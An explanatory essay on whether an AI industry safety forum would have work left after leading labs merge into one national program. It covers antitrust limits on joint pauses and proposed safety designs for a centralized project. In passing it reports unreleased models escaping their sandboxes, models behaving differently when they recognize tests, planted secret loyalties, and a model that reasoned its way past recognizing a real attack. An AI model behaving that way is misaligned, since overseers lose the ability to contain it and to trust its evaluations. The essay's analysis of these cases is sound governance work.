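# Whether an AI industry safety body would have a role after rival labs merge into one national program

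## What an AI safety forum does, and what a merger of the labs would change

An AI safety forum is a body that competing AI developers fund and govern so that they can share safety information and agree on good practice. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), which four American companies founded in 2023. Each company learns things about the dangers of its own models that would help the others, but has commercial and legal reasons not to share them. The Forum gives the companies a way to discuss these dangers. If a government merged the leading companies into one national program, they would no longer be competitors, and it is not obvious what purpose such a forum would then serve.

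No government had taken that step by early December 2026, but people in the industry had begun to discuss it openly. In March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said publicly that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) Altman added that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. In June, Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned that the momentum was with those who want to nationalize the leading labs, and said he had been telling other technology executives so for six months (Fortune, 2026).

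### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. They promised to use their technical expertise to benefit the wider field, for instance by improving evaluations and building a public library of solutions that other developers could adopt (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum called itself the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier AI models. The membership has apparently not changed since. The Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six companies, and its *Publications* page, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, contains no announcement of a seventh.

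All six members are American, so a merger in the United States could include all of them. A government could absorb Anthropic and OpenAI whole, because they exist to build AI models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have other businesses too, so it would more likely take only their AI divisions. That would leave very large firms that rent out computing power and sell products built on models. Those firms might still want a forum, though they might no longer qualify for this one.

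The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Executive director Chris Meserole leads it, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. Member fees fund its work, and it says it does not lobby. The founders planned an advisory board to help set priorities, but the Forum's current description of its governance doesn't mention one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. At least four of the six work on policy or external affairs, and none represents a government, a university or the public.

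The Forum is a small organization, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025. Programs took between 55 and 61 percent of spending in those two years, and most of the rest went to administration. This budget can pay for a modest staff, expert meetings and publications, but not for an independent laboratory able to test the largest models, which the Forum has never claimed to be. Because the same companies supply the members, the board and the fees, a merger would affect all three at once.

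A company must meet three criteria to join the Forum. First, it must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Second, it must have a record on safety. It has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It also has to run safety reviews throughout a model's life that can delay or suspend deployment, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. Third, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and helping to fund them for at least three years.

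The Forum evidently wrote these rules with companies in mind. A national program would easily pass the first test, but if it worked in secret, it would find it harder to publish its safety guidelines and admit third-party evaluators. The criteria also refer throughout to "member firms", and a national program would be an arm of the state rather than a firm.

The first criterion depends on what counts as a frontier model. For membership, the Forum defines this as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A developer whose newest model trails several systems released in the past six months therefore still qualifies if that model beats everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include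 more organizations that could contribute. The founders' July 2023 definition was narrower and covered only models more capable than the most advanced ones then in existence.

Legislators instead set their thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European Union law flags models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. These thresholds stay fixed until legislators amend them, whereas the Forum's rises as more capable models become available to the public. If a merged national program kept its best models secret, those models would never raise the Forum's threshold, because they would not be widely deployed. Developers outside the program could therefore continue to meet the Forum's definition however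 far they fell behind the secret models.

### What the Forum produces

The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses mainly on severe risks, such as the use of AI to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or to carry out advanced cyberattacks.

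Under the first mandate, the Forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. A typical example is a May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer should stop to assess the model further or add safeguards. The brief describes what the Forum calls an emerging industry consensus on where the core threshold for biology should lie, and gives first guidance on how to tell whether a model has reached it. Another brief, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: what developers should tell the public, what they should disclose only within trusted networks of experts, and what they should keep private. Much of the authority of both briefs comes from the fact that several companies, each with its own models and staff, converged on the same view.

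Research money has come mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that the four founding companies set up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors. These were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and detecting deceptive behavior in AI systems. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluating AI agents, and synthetic content. According to Meserole's letter in the annual report, the total allocated is more than $10 million, so little of the original pool can be left.

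The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio developed with a grant from the fund. Its 322 questions, many with original micrographs and photographs, measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts that test how useful a model would be at each stage of a bacterial attack. It was withholding them until a review had assessed whether publishing them would be hazardous.

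An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. Grant-making of this kind needs money and a competent manager, and it seems the easiest of the Forum's jobs to move elsewhere.

Information sharing is much more closely tied to the existence of rivals. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information in three categories:

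- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the material from which a model learns.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Here members can pass on information about who is attacking and by what route.
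- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Companies exchange such information because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and a company that first notices a dangerous new ability in its own model can warn others to look for it in theirs. But competitors who talk risk giving away trade secrets and breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between firms that are supposed to compete. Much of what the Forum built in the first year of the agreement consisted of legal and technical measures to address these risks. Inside a single national program, neither risk would keep the former members from sharing information.

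The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate biology and security work or an attack. The Forum gives no figures for how much members shared or how often, and no example of a harm that sharing prevented. Its account is credible, since six companies would hardly maintain the arrangement for nothing, but the Forum is reporting on its own work.

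The Forum's plans in the same update included trying voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and building additional secure channels between industry and governments as needed. Both would extend the network beyond the six firms that a merger in the United States might remove.

The Forum does not lobby, but it also addresses governments directly. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it submitted five formal comments to American authorities. Some went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The most recent, on the security of AI agents, went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models and works on AI standards. In June 2026 the Forum testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In each case, one body speaking for several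 companies gave the government information it might otherwise have had to collect from each company separately.

### What would count as a merger

A "national program" here means a single project, under one government's direct control, that has absorbed the country's leading AI labs. The "merger" is the step that creates it, whether by purchase, legislation or compulsion. Both terms are narrower than "nationalization" and "a Manhattan Project for AI," which can mean almost any large increase in the government's role.

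The fullest treatment of the idea is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The paper describes a "US National Project" in which the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development and tries to stop other countries from catching up. Barnett and Scher write that the government might nationalize the existing developers, start its own project or form a public-private partnership, and that it might either centralize all frontier development or back one favored company. Only centralization is clearly a merger, because an industry would remain if the favored company still had competitors or if a government laboratory worked alongside private ones.

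Barnett and Scher also leave open whether a national project should be one large undertaking or an umbrella over several distinct ones. Teams with separate models and managers under a common owner could still learn from one another, and some internal version of the Forum might help them do so. A fully unified program would have only one set of practices, so it would have no others to compare them with internally.

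Under partial state control, which stops short of all this, the government has power over labs that remain separate organizations. Senator Mark Warner's bill of September 2026 is an example. It would require AI companies to test new models for safety and security before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*), but would leave the companies separate.

### Who has proposed a single program, and who objects

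The most official proposal came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission stressed public-private partnerships but set out no specific investment strategy, according to Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The comparison with the wartime project that built the atomic bomb suggests a merger, but large government contracts with labs that stayed separate would also have satisfied the recommendation.

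In "The Project", part of a 2024 essay, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led AGI program, and that Washington would decide to commit fully to one. Barnett and Scher based their scenario partly on this essay and partly on the writing of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

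By the second half of 2026, the calls for public ownership were coming from critics of the industry and had less to do with racing China. In August, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the United States should take over the two companies if investors turned away from them. They suggested that the models could then serve democratic values instead of corporate profit. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization without that condition in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), an October 30 column that described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners cannot be trusted to hold. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that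 the owners should get nothing and proposed taking the companies under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry.

A state could own both OpenAI and Anthropic without merging them. If it ran them as two public laboratories, they would still have information to share with each other. Most of the 2026 debate concerns who should own the labs and who should profit from them. How many labs there should be gets much less attention, although a safety forum's role depends on that number rather than on ownership.

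Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns companies, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Thierer mainly argues that markets show which approaches work because many firms try different ones. If the government owned the firms, officials would have to decide in advance which companies to support and which technical solutions to pursue. He would rather address the risks of AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

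In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) criticizes the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI that gives the proposals much of their appeal. Gibbons accepts that in both fields a single person can make a decision that endangers millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, when a president orders its use, whereas Gibbons expects most of the harm from AI to come later, when people misuse models that a company has already released. Someone could accept this objection and still favor public ownership on other grounds.

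Barnett and Scher discuss the national project at length because they think the United States may well attempt it, though they advise against it. They grant that a centralized project could apply safeguards uniformly and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, and that it might be easier to slow down because fewer developers would have to agree. But they see a high risk of war, authoritarian abuse and loss of control of the AI systems, because a government in a race has little time for caution. They would prefer an international capacity to halt dangerous AI development.

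None of these writers asks what would become of the industry's own safety bodies. Barnett and Scher come nearest. One of their roughly 400 research questions is which good institutions to carry into a national project, and they advise improving those institutions now so that better versions survive. Their examples are if-then commitments (promises to take a stated precaution once a model reaches a stated capability), safety teams and their research, deliberate attempts to find flaws in a lab's own alignment methods, transparency and accountability, and the evaluation of models. They don't list an industry forum. One organization can do nearly everything on the list alone or with an outside examiner, so those practices could pass into a merged program more or less intact. A forum can't be carried over in the same way, because it is a relation between organizations.

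No published study appears to take the question further, so any answer has to be an inference from the Forum's own documents, general writing on national AI projects, and industries where companies, inspectors and states have divided up similar work. The inference is easier to check one function at a time, because the Forum's five functions depend on separate companies to different degrees. Sharing information requires at least two parties who know different things. Agreeing on practice requires at least two who do the same work and could do it differently. Funding research requires donors, who need not be AI companies. Drafting standards requires technical knowledge and somebody willing to adopt the result. Speaking to governments requires a speaker whom the government does not already employ.

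## The case that the body would have no work left

The simplest answer is that the Forum would have nothing to do. A safety forum exists because competing labs find it hard to tell each other about dangers without giving away trade secrets or breaking antitrust law, and hard to delay a risky model when they may lose customers and staff to a lab that doesn't. After a merger, there would be no domestic competitor to inform or fall behind. The Forum could have been useful and still become unnecessary, just as two government ministries no longer need a committee to coordinate them once they combine.

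A lab can hold back alone for a time, but it loses ground to its rivals, and presumably loses more the longer it waits. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after another escape, and later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman had meanwhile told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be hard to reach. A merged program would have no domestic rivals to lose ground to if it paused.

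### How many channels a merger would remove

If every organization in a group of n shares information with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each has n−1 partners and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. The Forum's six members make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and a single program makes none.

Even a partial merger would remove most of the body's work. Suppose a government merged the AI work of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but left out Amazon and Microsoft. That would leave three organizations and reduce the pairs among them from 15 to three. Six of the original pairs linked the merged labs to one another and would become internal to the program. Eight linked a merged lab to Amazon or Microsoft and would shrink to two. The pair of Amazon and Microsoft would stay unchanged, as the only one still linking two private competitors.

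Three organizations might not need a forum. A forum needs one link to each member, while direct coordination needs one between each pair of members, so a forum reduces the number of links only when it has more than three members. With six members, it replaces 15 links with six. With three members it saves none, and with two it adds one.

This count is crude because it treats all channels as equally useful and leaves out a forum's other work, such as writing guidance and giving its members a legally careful setting in which to talk. But members need that setting because they compete with each other.

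### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply one of two tests. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

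Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, and a safety motive may not save them. Two labs might agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford more safety research, or decide that one will serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work. Felstead warns that courts could treat either deal as plainly illegal. Exchanging planned prices or release dates is risky even without a formal agreement, because it helps companies coordinate. Joint testing and sharing incident reports are much safer and would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason.

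Companies may still avoid lawful cooperation if they aren't sure it is lawful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this restriction. Tests before release would be more useful, since the developer could still change the model or withhold it.

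The hardest case is a joint pause in development, because a pause restricts output. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should also stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. Felstead assesses the legal risk of the four forms they considered:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Labs promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. The risk is low, because there is no agreement.
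- **A pausing agreement.** Labs sign a contract to commission outside tests, tell each other about failures and pause together. The risk is considerable, because a court could treat the contract as a plain restriction of output.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model or a competitor's fails. One company's failure would still suppress another's output, but the auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
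- **A legal requirement.** The government orders the pause, and labs that obey don't violate antitrust law.

The same halt in research can thus be lawful or unlawful depending on how it comes about. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to something like a small, voluntary merger of effort. If a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI is to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead argues that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but that assistance would presumably require the other project's consent, and the arrangement might then count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

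Felstead's Lawfare article proposes ways to reduce the antitrust risk of cooperation. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could also copy a 2015 law's antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could revive the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbor for AI safety research. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in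 advance.

Six months after that article appeared, the risk materialized in a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models' capabilities, and that commercial incentives could make the dangers worse. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

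The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work for safety but object to the companies doing so together, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). As evidence that coordination began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees offered that pressure as a reason for governments to act, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as part of a conspiracy. They may struggle to prove one, because public statements of support are weaker evidence than a contract and courts, as Felstead notes, have declined to treat tacit coordination as a violation. Still, a company's lawyers would have good reason to worry about what its executives say to competitors.

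Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though officials would not have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Regulators could issue guidance sooner than Congress could pass an exemption, but private plaintiffs could still sue, as Felstead points out. Private plaintiffs brought the September case.

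The antitrust problem disappears inside one organization, because the offense requires an agreement between at least two competitors. A laboratory head who tells two teams to stop training has not agreed to anything with a competitor. A national program would also be following government orders, so its pauses would resemble those required by law. Antitrust law restricts mergers too, but if Congress created the program by statute, it could settle that question in the same statute. Six companies that agree to pause for a month risk a lawsuit, but merging would remove that risk even though it would permanently end competition between them.

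### A limit that rivals must negotiate

A proposal OpenAI made in November 2026 shows how much separate labs must negotiate to exercise restraint. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wanted common rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They were not asking for a merger, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power.

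Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. At each step the model assigns a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over a large sample is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

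OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores a few days earlier. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which a complete system for pacing AI would have to offset. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant, so a lab could keep improving its product while staying within the limit.

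In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that with perplexity held constant, open-weight reasoning models have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

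For such a limit to work, the labs would have to settle what to measure, where to set the first threshold, who should check compliance and what should happen to a lab that broke the rules. Constantin points out that the proposal left the last three open. The limit could also raise an antitrust problem. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, which sounds like the low-risk, voluntary kind of pause, but a limit the labs formally agreed on would look more like a pausing agreement. Amodei, meanwhile, had turned toward legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. A law would avoid the antitrust problem, but President Trump had already rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

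The director of a national program could set a limit by order, without anyone having to reveal a commercial position or persuade a competitor. The director could also combine perplexity with any other measure that the program's scientists found useful. But a merger would not make the choice of measure any more likely to be right. If perplexity is a poor guide to what a finished model can do, it is just as poor a guide inside one organization.

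### What a single program could build instead

A more detailed version of the redundancy argument can draw on *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which uses interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how to make a merged American program safer. The paper takes no position on whether the government should create such a program. It also doesn't discuss the Forum, so any comparison between the two is an inference.

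The design centers on one set of pause thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which work must stop until the project has found effective safeguards. Some AI developers already set thresholds of this kind for themselves, in published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to a Frontier Model Forum technical report. But competition can weaken those promises. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A project with no domestic competitors could apply one standard without that pressure.

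Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by contacting a single designated person. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it within an hour in a report to the compliance and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide if nobody settled the matter sooner. The president could also order an immediate halt.

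The board would be a civilian-led group of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to approve or block the training of larger models and the use of finished ones for research. Before each major step, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the technical team's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe. The board would have more power than most of its precedents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the facilities that make American nuclear weapons, can demand access and require the Energy Department to respond to its recommendations, but it can't require the department to accept them.

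Below the board, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two separate teams. Internal auditors would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help decide whether to proceed, so that a wish to continue would not bias its estimates. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the case. In the AI project, a representative could speak for a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous.

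| Part of the design | Forum function it would replace | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and emergency channels | Sharing vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Staff must report, and the information goes to the project's leaders |
| One set of pause thresholds | Seeking agreement on thresholds | The project needs no consensus among companies |
| Board with binding authority | Identifying good practice | The board can block a training run, while the Forum can only advise |
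| Internal audit | Comparing members' safety practices | Auditors see much more, but of only one organization |
| Risk-monitoring team | Improving methods of evaluation | The team applies the methods to live decisions |
| Dissent channels | None | Individual staff gain a formal way to object |

The design in most respects improves on the work the Forum does among its members. It replaces voluntary exchange between companies with a duty to report, and advice with orders. The Forum has never had the power to stop a member from training a model, and its members would be unlikely to grant it that power.

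Several of the Forum's functions have no counterpart in the project's design, though. The design includes internal safety teams but no grants for independent researchers, such as those who built the Virology Capabilities Test, and nobody to write guidance or draft standards for developers outside the project. The government would no longer need a trade body to speak for the merged labs, but companies outside the project would still need one. The redundancy argument works well for what the six members do for one another, but it works poorly for these functions because they serve people outside those companies.

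### Whether one program would behave as one

The argument also depends on a merged program acting as one organization with one aim. But if the former labs survived as divisions, each with its own models and managers, they could go on competing for computing power, promotion and credit. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody yet knows which will work, and warns that organizational incentives tend to favor people who assess safety less cautiously. Four divisions would form six pairs, just as the four companies did. But antitrust law would no longer obstruct information sharing, and a common superior could order it. The divisions might still want an internal version of the Forum, but an industry body with its own board and member fees would be an awkward way to provide one.

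Competition with other countries is a more serious problem. The purpose of an American program would probably be to reach AGI before China. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that if its tests were inconclusive, its leaders might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake them. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less careful than it should have been. The design would therefore separate the people who track foreign programs from those who build the models, so that the builders could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. A merger would remove the domestic reason to cut corners but might strengthen the foreign one. The American Forum could do little about that as it stands, since all its members would be inside the program.

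The redundancy argument compares an existing forum with safeguards that don't exist yet, which is perhaps its largest gap. The proposed board needs an act of Congress, and Felstead says congressional gridlock is an obstacle even to modest changes in antitrust law. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the legal protection of staff who use dissent channels is untested, that few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, and that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If the board applies its rules strictly, that last problem makes long pauses likely, which would give a government in a hurry a reason to weaken the board or never create it.

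The program could also begin before Congress had voted on a board, if the president were able to assemble it under the Defense Production Act by compelling companies to accept government contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The merged labs would bring several safety frameworks, each with its own thresholds and tests, and somebody would have to reconcile them while training continued. The Forum's staff have experience of that kind of work and would be an obvious group to ask.

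## Whether a single program would need an outside body to replace its lost rivals

Rival labs check one another as well as push one another to hurry, and a merger would end both. The redundancy argument deals mainly with the pressure to hurry. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Their rough research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), considers what would change if all Western AGI development happened in one project. They don't discuss the Forum or any other industry body, but if their reasoning is right, somebody outside the merged program would have to provide the checks that rivals once did.

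### What rivals contribute to safety

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would feel less pressure to race against other Western developers. They doubt the gain would be large, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could also slow separate companies down. They also point out that competition can improve safety. A developer has reason to look for faults in a competitor's system, to publish safety research to appear more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to neglect safety, but a merger would weaken both the benefits and the pressure.

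Their main worry is the concentration of power. A merged project would have more resources than any of the labs had separately, and fewer people outside it would have both the technical skill to recognize malpractice and an incentive to expose it. A competing lab has both, whereas a newspaper may lack the skill, and the project's own engineers could lose their jobs for speaking out, or go to prison if the work is classified. The project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several labs could, since there is only one president and officials have limited time. That would make the government less independent of the project it had to supervise.

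Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a model with a secret loyalty, which someone has trained to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its users impartially. Such a model could behave normally for almost everyone. Finding the loyalty would take skilled people who could study the model closely and did not answer to whoever planted it. Hadshar and Davidson think it would probably be easier to plant such a loyalty undetected in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it. The project would also have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so a small group could keep them for itself. They think both effects raise the risk of a coup.

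A single project could have checks and balances, and the government could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson regard such arrangements as weaker than real competition because they would be policies that officials could reverse. A company that neglects safety may lose customers to a rival, but a national program that closed its own audit office would have no rival to lose them to.

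Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but they are more confident that the answer is very unclear. They list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a centralized project could protect its models from theft. Regulation might fail to restrain separate companies, or China might speed up less in response to centralization than they expect. Somebody might design a single project that could resist a coup, though they had seen no convincing plan for one. Readers who think AI is likely to escape human control might also worry more about that than about concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate.

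They also think the difference between a good and a bad single project matters more than the choice between one project and several. Even someone who favors a merger could therefore have reason to want an outside check.

The note argues from incentives rather than cases, but a case from 2026 fits it well. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar recounted the company's chronology of several incidents during safety evaluations. In one, the model Mythos 5 correctly recognized that publishing a package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

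The dates make it likely, though not certain, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. A merged program would have no competitor to make such a disclosure. But the news might have traveled faster if OpenAI's and Anthropic's teams had belonged to one organization with a duty to report.

### Two laboratories under one government

A state could try to keep the benefits of rivalry by running rival laboratories inside its own program. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed for a second weapons laboratory, because Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government opened one at Livermore in 1952. Its supporters wanted faster progress and a competitor for Los Alamos, and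 safety review was at most a side benefit.

Los Alamos and Livermore now belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), as does a third laboratory, Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) examines how the three check one another. During the Cold War, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore routinely competed to design warheads. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally, because they could find out whether a design worked by detonating it.

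The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The National Academies called a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", and without tests the laboratories had to rely much more on expert critics. Specialists at Los Alamos and Livermore now question each other's calculations and the results of subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

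The committee found these reviews healthy. They had increased confidence in the weapons, improved understanding of the physics and identified cheaper ways to extend the life of old warheads. It recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams that use different methods, so that each could continue to review the other's work on critical questions. Its main complaint was that, except for the largest reviews, neither laboratory had written guidance on when a review was necessary, who should take part or what to do about the findings.

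Sandia can still test its components, so its reviews serve more to control costs and reduce the number of expensive tests. Advanced AI seems closer to the warheads, because developers can test a model in many ways but can't safely find out whether it would seize control by giving it a real chance to. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, an effect that the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI demonstrated together, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A second team of experts is worth more when tests can't settle a question.

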